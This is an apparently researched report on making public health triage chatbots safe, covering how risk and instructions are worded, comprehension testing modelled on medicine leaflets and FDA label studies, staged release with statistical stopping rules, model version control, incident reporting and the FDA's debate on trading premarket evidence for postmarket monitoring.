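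A chatbot might reply that a heart attack is "unlikely" when the risk is 2%. The average reader would take this to mean 18%, while others would take it to mean "no" and not seek care. A language model may also use the same word for risks of 2% and 20% in different conversations. Telling the model to give percentages instead would be worse if it made them up. Unless the service has a reliable figure for similar patients, the chatbot should leave out the probability and tell the user what to do.

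### Naming the action, the time limit and the signs

Much triage advice contains no probability, so research on numbers covers only part of the problem. Compare two messages to a woman with mild stomach pain:

- "Seek care if your symptoms worsen."
- "Phone your GP if you still have the pain at 8 tomorrow morning. Call 111 straight away, day or night, if it moves to the lower right of your tummy, you get a fever or you can't keep water down."

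The first message leaves her to decide which service to contact, how soon, and what "worsen" means. Pain that has stayed the same for a week isn't worse, though it may need a doctor. Pain from an inflamed appendix can ease for a while after the appendix bursts, even though the danger has increased. The second message gives her things she can check.

But she may treat the list as complete and ignore a sign that isn't on it, such as fainting. Listing every possible sign would make the message too long. Yang and colleagues describe an online experiment with 1,119 adults in which extra explanation reduced understanding of side effects. Ending the list with "or if anything else worries you" adds only six words.

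The reviews of number formats don't compare instructions like these, so the case for the second message rests mostly on reasoning. A service could easily test the two messages by randomly assigning people to read one of them and asking what they would do if they developed a fever at midnight.

### One poor answer, rewritten

In this invented case, a 34-year-old woman in England tells a chatbot that it has burned when she pees for two days. She says that she isn't pregnant and has no fever or back pain. The chatbot replies:

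> Your symptoms are commonly associated with a urinary tract infection. Serious complications are rare, and early treatment can halve the risk. You may wish to consider seeking medical attention if symptoms persist or worsen. I am an AI assistant and this is not medical advice.

A better reply, once clinicians had approved its content, might be:

> See a pharmacist today. You may have a urine infection, and a pharmacist can often treat it without a GP appointment. Call 111 straight away, day or night, if you feel hot and shivery, get pain in your back or side, or start being sick, or if anything else worries you. Call your GP if you aren't better two days after starting treatment.

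| Original | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a possible cause | Starts with the action and the deadline | Someone who reads only one line learns what to do |
| "Commonly" and "rare" | Removed | Readers interpret them very differently, and she doesn't need the probability to act |
| "Halve the risk" | Removed | It persuades her without telling her how large the risk is |
| "You may wish to consider" | "See" and "Call" | The polite wording makes the visit sound optional |
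| "Medical attention" | A pharmacist, 111 or a GP | She knows which service to contact |
| "Persist or worsen" | A number of days and a list of signs | She can check whether each applies to her |
| "This is not medical advice" | Removed from the reply | It contradicts the advice above it |

The new version may still confuse some readers, who might count the two days from when they read it instead of from the start of treatment. An editor could easily miss this, but asking ten people when they would call the GP might reveal it.

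### Disclaimers, tone and official branding

Evidence on disclaimers is mostly indirect. Ancker and colleagues reviewed research on adding an explanation of uncertainty to a stated risk, such as a warning that nobody can predict one person's future. In the three findings they summarised, the explanation didn't change how likely people thought the event was. It also didn't change how worried they were, where researchers asked about worry. People may skim such sentences, in which case "this is not medical advice" would be poor protection. However, these findings don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

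In February 2026 a team led from Birmingham announced a guide to help the public use health chatbots safely. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* (2026) warns that a chatbot may agree with what its user already believes. A guide could help people who use commercial chatbots, but a government that runs its own chatbot can fix this fault instead of warning users about it.

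The evidence also supports few firm conclusions about tone. In the 339-person leaflet trial, changing "may affect" to "will affect" made no real difference to how people judged the risk, but changing one verb is a weak test of how people respond to a chatbot that uses a confident tone for ten messages. Benda and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that any way of presenting differences in risk affects trust, so a supplier that claims its wording "builds trust" should have to show its own data.

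Some kinds of persuasion work, but they can work just as well when the advice is wrong. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people become more willing to choose an option after reading that most people like them chose it, or after reading stories about people who benefited. Official branding probably also makes people more willing to follow advice, but how much is unclear.

Suppose that 20,000 users have an emergency, and a chatbot correctly tells 19,000 of them to go to hospital but wrongly tells the other 1,000 that they don't need to. If a government logo raises the share who follow its advice from 70% to 90%, 3,800 more of the first group go to hospital, but 200 fewer of the second group do. The logo therefore increases the total number who go, but it would reduce that number if the chatbot missed more emergencies than it caught.

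Volunteers could read a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong advice about invented patients, with the disclaimer, tone and logo varied at random. Researchers would count how often people followed the correct advice and how often they rejected the wrong advice, then explain the errors to them. This would be a better test than asking people how much they trust the chatbot, which would not show whether they follow the right advice. A disclaimer is useful if it makes people reject more of the wrong advice without making them reject more of the correct advice.

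### Sixteen of 20 readers

European law requires medicine makers to consult target patient groups about the leaflet in the box. In the usual test, an interviewer gives someone the leaflet and asks a question, such as what to do after missing a dose. The reader has to find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words.

Under the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, at least 90% of test readers should be able to find each piece of information in a medicine leaflet, and 90% of those who find it should understand it. That comes to 81% of readers, which in practice means 16 of 20, usually tested in two rounds of ten. The leaflet has to pass on every question, so good answers about storage can't make up for poor answers about overdose. In 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the underlying medicines law, so a service that uses this pass mark should check the version in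 force.

A leaflet can follow the official template and still fail. In one study that Yang and colleagues reviewed, a leaflet in the Commission's own design met the 16-of-20 threshold on only three of 15 key points, while a version by information designers met it on eight. In another, readers of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found, so finding information was the larger problem. A chatbot has an advantage because it gives users the answer directly, but it loses that advantage if an important detail, such as a deadline, doesn't appear until the fifth paragraph.

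Twenty readers are enough to find bad wording but too few to measure precisely how many people understand a message. A message that only 70% of the public understood would still have about a 24% chance of passing the test, and one that 60% understood would have about a 5% chance. That risk may be tolerable for a leaflet that a pharmacist can explain, but developers of a national chatbot should test its most important messages on hundreds of people.

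### How the FDA tests non-prescription labels

For medicines sold without a prescription, the FDA relies on three kinds of study. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label. A self-selection study tests whether they can tell if the medicine is suitable for them, given their own health. In an actual-use study, people take the medicine home and researchers track how they use it. The FDA doesn't set one pass mark for every label, so researchers set a target for each message in advance, with higher targets where a mistake would do more harm.

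The label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, shows why each message needs its own target. The FDA's programme tested the label on 710 people. According to Yang and colleagues, 95.8% recognised a suspected overdose and 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose. But only 90.3% understood that they should call the emergency services immediately, and 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking, giving the drug and calling. About 134 people got some part of it wrong. A chatbot test should likewise count a user as having understood only if they can state all three of the action, the deadline and the warning signs.

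A pilot label for a contraceptive pill did even better overall, reaching at least 95% on ten of its 11 main objectives. But only 89% of readers understood that people who have had a blood clot should not take it. Misunderstanding that warning could be fatal, and an average across all the messages would have hidden its lower score.

These studies also show that a user satisfaction survey can't replace a comprehension test. In a national survey, 87% of Americans who remembered receiving an official medication guide rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. In a separate study, patients averaged 52.7% on questions about the content of such guides, and those with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower.

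Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed that better official leaflets or labels reduced medication errors or hospital visits. People need to understand advice to use medicines safely, but the link between understanding and safe use is less certain than the pass marks suggest.

### A text that changes every time

All of these tests depend on everyone reading the same words. A language model may write a clear message for one user and then make the deadline hard to find in the next reply, so the tests apply only partly to chatbots.

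| Existing test | Version for a chatbot | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet user test | Readers explain the action, deadline and warning signs | A leaflet's wording is fixed |
| Label comprehension study | A larger test with a target for each critical message | Users can ask the chatbot questions, and its replies may change the advice |
| Self-selection study | People outside the tool's scope try to use it | The chatbot can ask about age or pregnancy, so its questions need testing too |
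| Actual-use study | Follow-up of what pilot users did | The model may change before the study ends |

A service can avoid much of the problem by using fixed wording for the most important messages. The model can generate the rest of the conversation, but clinicians write the messages about calling 999, seeing a GP today or staying at home, and the software inserts them unchanged. The leaflet test then applies almost directly, though readers should see each message within a realistic conversation, because the model's surrounding text may weaken it.

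When the model writes the advice itself, testers have to sample replies as well as readers. If 5% of replies are confusing, a test that shows one reply to 20 readers has a 95% chance of using a clear one. If each reader sees a different reply, the chance that at least one reply is confusing rises to 64%. A larger test should use hundreds of replies and show each one to several readers, so that testers can tell whether a reply was badly worded or a reader was not paying attention.

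Tests should also cover follow-up questions. A user who reads "see a doctor today" may ask whether tomorrow morning would do, and unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can weaken its advice in reply. Testers should let participants ask whatever they like before asking them to explain the advice, and should mark the explanation against the correct level of care, not the chatbot's last message.

An actual-use study transfers best to chatbots because it measures what people do, whatever wording they received. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, and it exposes real patients to bad advice. A service should run the comprehension tests first to catch obvious faults before they reach patients.

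Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can check whether users understand its advice. Doctors and pharmacists do this with a method called teach-back, in which they ask patients to say in their own words what they will do. A chatbot could ask, "What will you do if you get a fever tonight?" and correct a wrong answer immediately. This would suit advice about self-care or seeing a GP, but in an emergency the extra question would delay the call for help.

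### Reading level, translation and the CDC's index

Software can screen thousands of replies for reading level in minutes. The usual formulas count the words in each sentence and the syllables in each word, then convert them into a school grade. Official US medication guides have a reading level of around grade 10 or 11, which is far too high for a public service. But the formulas don't measure meaning, so "Call 999 if the pain stops" and "Call 999 if the pain stays" get the same score. The SAFE-Triage study found that one tool scored better on its readability formula, while clinicians thought the other was clearer.

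The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offers a broader check, the Clear Communication Index. A reviewer scores a text on up to 20 items, including whether it has one main message, gives readers instructions and uses words they know. A text needs at least 90 out of 100 to pass. The rewritten reply about the urine infection would score much better than the original because it begins with an instruction.

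The index is a checklist for the writer or reviewer, so a text can pass before any patient has read it. A text also earns credit for explaining a numerical risk with words or a picture. Putting "common" beside a percentage could earn that credit, but it made people in the 339-person trial overestimate the risk. A picture would be safer, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong support for pictures that show everyone in the group, such as 100 small figures with five coloured in.

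Each translation should be tested separately. Yang and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 128 people, the effect of particular wording in the EU leaflet template varied between two languages, even though the structure was the same. Even if "A&E" is accurately translated as "accident and emergency", someone who has just moved to England may not know that it is part of a hospital, that it is open all night or that it treats people who haven't had an accident. Native speakers should explain the advice back in their own language and say where they would go.

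## Staged release, model updates and stopping rules

Tests before launch are usually too small to reveal rare faults. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. A trial of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of including no such case, and a trial would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A national chatbot that handles a million conversations a year would produce about 100. In the Boston trial of Google's AMIE, supervisors stopped none of 100 conversations, but that result is compatible with a true stoppage rate of almost 3%.

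The chatbot can also change after the tests. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned about changes by the product's maker, models that keep evolving, and updates by the foundation model's supplier. A supplier's update can reach patients before the health service knows about it. The launch decision should therefore include written commitments about who gets the chatbot next, what would stop the release and who tests each change.

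### Four stages of release

A service can let the chatbot reach patients gradually and require evidence at each stage before it moves to the next.

1. **Shadow deployment.** While staff handle every case as usual, clinicians judge how urgent each one was without seeing the chatbot's hidden advice. To pass, the chatbot must stay within the service's limits on missed emergencies and false alarms when patients describe their own symptoms. It must also keep working at the busiest times.
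2. **Supervised use.** A clinician reads each reply before the patient does and corrects it if necessary. A second clinician judges a sample of cases without seeing the chatbot's advice. To pass, the chatbot must meet the limit on misses as if nobody had corrected it, and handovers to nurses and ambulances must work day and night.
3. **A limited public group.** The advice now goes straight to patients, perhaps at 20 GP practices, who have agreed that researchers may link their conversations to hospital and death records. To pass, the chatbot must again meet the limits, for each main group of patients as well as overall. The service must also have traced nearly everyone whom the chatbot advised to stay at home.
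4. **General release.** The service opens the chatbot to more areas in steps, for example to 5% of the population, then 25%, then everyone. It takes each step only if monitoring has found no reason to stop, and the monitoring continues for as long as the chatbot runs.

If the service randomly chooses which areas get the chatbot first, the areas still waiting provide a comparison. It would be a strong warning if late treatment for heart attacks rose only in areas with the chatbot.

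Fixing the full release date in advance, as NHS England has done for the NHS App, makes it harder to stop at stage three. It is safer to publish the conditions for each stage and treat the dates as estimates.

### A stopping rule with 200 emergencies

Suppose the limited public stage runs until 200 users have had a true emergency, and the service has set a limit of 5% on the share of emergencies the chatbot misses. If 2% of users have an emergency, the stage will need about 10,000 users. A chatbot with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 10 of the 200 on average, but it could easily miss 7 or 13 by chance, so an eleventh miss is weak evidence that the chatbot is over the limit.

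The binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing k or more misses if the true rate is 5%:

P(at least k misses) = 1 − the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(200, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(200 − i)

Here C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of 200. The chance is 7.8% for 15 or more misses and 4.4% for 16 or more. Sixteen is therefore the first count that a chatbot within the limit would reach less than 5% of the time. The same distribution shows how few misses the chatbot needs to pass:

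| Misses in 200 emergencies | How often a chatbot at the 5% limit would do this | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2.6% | Move on, if the other conditions are met |
| 5 to 15 | 93% | Stay at this stage and collect more cases |
| 16 or more | 4.4% | Stop |

As with the launch tests, the plan has to fix the size of any extension in advance, along with its thresholds.

This rule would stop a chatbot 86% of the time if it misses 10% of emergencies, but only 54% of the time if it misses 8%. Stopping at 14 misses instead would raise the second figure to 74%, but would also wrongly stop 13% of chatbots that are exactly at the limit. There is a good case for stopping at 14, because a wrongful stop causes some weeks of delay, while failing to stop a dangerous chatbot leaves patients using it.

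The service should stop at the sixteenth miss, even if it has seen only 120 emergencies. Stopping early doesn't raise the chance of a wrongful stop, because the count of misses can't fall later. The service could also stop if the chatbot misses seven of the first 50 emergencies, which would happen only 1.2% of the time if its true miss rate were at the 5% limit. A death that better advice would probably have prevented should pause the release immediately, regardless of the number of misses.

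After a stop, the provider would:

1. Replace the chatbot's triage advice with a fixed message that gives the emergency number and the telephone line.
2. Phone the users whom it recently told to stay at home, starting with those who mentioned a red flag.
3. Have clinicians read every missed case and look for a common cause.
4. Repair the fault, rerun the launch tests and return to shadow deployment.
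5. Start the count again at zero when the repaired chatbot reaches the public group.

The first step works only if the telephone line has enough staff. If the service has already cut call handlers because the chatbot took over their work, stopping the chatbot may look more dangerous than leaving it on. Written authority to stop it should also belong to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date, such as the clinical safety officer.

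### Version control and retesting

Suppliers often let customers connect either to their latest model or to a dated version that stays the same until they retire it. A health chatbot should use a dated version. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes with their supplier. The notice period has to be longer than the launch tests. If the tests need four months and the supplier gives three months' notice, the service has to switch to a model it hasn't finished testing or turn the chatbot off.

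A contract with a model's supplier doesn't prove that the model hasn't changed. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that manufacturers who build devices on another company's model often have limited information about its design and training. The FDA has asked how these manufacturers should detect model updates, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples of what the FDA has in mind.

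One technical control, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, is to rerun a set of tests every night. How much this detects depends on the number of test cases. If an update makes the chatbot miss 1% of the emergencies it used to recognise, a random set of 50 of those emergencies has a 61% chance of including none of the missed ones. With 299 cases, the chance falls to 5%.

The service should rerun the launch tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its source material, because small edits can have large effects. For example, a new page about heartburn might make the chatbot more likely to attribute chest pain to indigestion. Software can repeat all the emergency cases each time. Tests with people are more expensive, but a change that affects the wording of advice needs a new comprehension test. A new model should go back to shadow deployment.

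In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it expects, how it will test them and how they might affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* mentions performance targets that the revised algorithm must reach. According to Covington, the first such plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress authorised them.

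A health service could write a similar plan into its contract even if its chatbot isn't a medical device. The plan might let the supplier update vaccination dates or correct a clinic's address, as long as the chatbot still passes all the emergency tests. A new model, a new group of users or the removal of a red-flag rule would need a new launch decision.

Such a plan can cover only expected changes, and the buyer of a foundation model often can't predict what an update will alter. Lenz points out that US quality rules require new verification when a maker changes a device's design, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The chatbot's users may change too, for example when a new infection brings unfamiliar symptoms. The service should therefore also repeat the tests on a schedule, with some new cases each time.

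Retesting can delay urgent repairs. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice about babies with fever, then while testers check the repair, its operators can restore the last version that passed or show a fixed message to everyone who mentions the subject.

### Incident reports and published results

A doctor treating a heart attack patient who sought care late may not know that a chatbot had told the patient to rest. Emergency departments and ambulance crews need a simple way to record whether a patient used the chatbot first, and users and their families need a way to report bad advice. The service should also collect reports of near misses, such as a case where a man ignored the chatbot's advice to stay at home and turned out to have appendicitis.

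Makers of medical devices have a legal duty to report serious incidents to the regulator. The supplier of a chatbot outside the device rules may have no such duty, so the contract should create one. It could require the supplier to tell the service within 24 hours of learning about a possible death or serious injury, and require the service to decide the same day whether to pause the chatbot.

When a chatbot's mistake is reported, a service that keeps its conversations can search them for other people who described the same symptoms and received the same advice, which is harder to do with calls to nurses. One report can therefore help the service find several patients who still need help. This works only if the service can lawfully store the conversations and contact the people in them.

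The service should publish the conditions for each stage before it begins and the results, including failures, soon after it ends. Otherwise a supplier whose chatbot failed in one region could sell it to another that doesn't know about the failure. Routine reports should give the number of conversations, emergencies and known misses for each version, and the share of users the service managed to trace. A count of incidents alone is hard to interpret, because it may rise when the chatbot gets worse or when more people learn how to report a problem.

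### Less proof before launch, more monitoring after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device in exchange for more monitoring after launch. As Arnold & Porter describe it, this monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the product's work and watching for a decline in performance. Patients, health care providers and device companies were among those who commented on the paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

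Innolitics, which announced that it would file a comment, makes a strong case for replacing some premarket evidence with monitoring after launch. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of people, months before the public gets the product. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted, and it continues after the regulator's review has ended. Innolitics also says that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. In its view, the change would save companies time and money and give the FDA more evidence. Innolitics would benefit because its clients are device makers, but its main point is supported by the difficulty of detecting rare harms, since no affordable trial will find every fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

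The case against accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterward is that the monitoring may not happen, or may not be good enough to replace the missing evidence. This argument combines points that several groups made about narrower questions. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups commenting on the FDA's paper wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Owens welcomes the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose, which is also a reason not to rely on them yet.

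Device makers have resisted stricter monitoring rules. Commenting on an earlier FDA request, AdvaMed, which represents them, argued that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring could undermine safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association, also commenting on that request, warned against "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. These objections don't amount to opposition to accepting less evidence before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards, but they suggest that a regulator that did so could struggle to get the monitoring it expected.

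The FDA may also need new legal powers to enforce monitoring after launch, according to Lenz, who notes that the agency has suggested a similar trade before but has been reluctant to use it. That earlier guidance concerned devices whose effectiveness was still in question. A triage chatbot also raises a safety question, because wrongly telling someone to stay at home can kill them if they would otherwise have sought help.

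The case against the trade is stronger for a free public service with anonymous users, because monitoring can count only the misses that somebody finds. A chatbot that misses 10% of emergencies, twice the limit in the stopping rule above, would miss about 20 out of 200. If the service can trace only half of those, it would find about ten, the number it would expect from a chatbot at the 5% limit. The chance of reaching the 16 known misses that trigger a stop would fall from 86% to about 4%. Most of the harm would continue while the published figures looked acceptable.

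The financial argument is also weaker for such a service. A government doesn't need sales revenue to survive until launch, and it can pay a supplier for each stage of testing. People still lose out from delay if the chatbot is better than what they use now, but its operators can test whether it is better during the limited public stage, while they know who the users are.

Even when users are anonymous, repeated tests can show that the chatbot has changed, and clinicians can find bad advice by reading conversations, though neither method shows what happened to the patient. These checks may be enough for a chatbot that explains vaccination schedules, where a wrong answer usually does limited harm. For triage advice, launching with weaker evidence and relying on later monitoring is easier to defend if users log in, as they do in the NHS App, and the service can link their conversations to hospital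 and death records. Even then, the service should show before launch that it can trace nearly all users.
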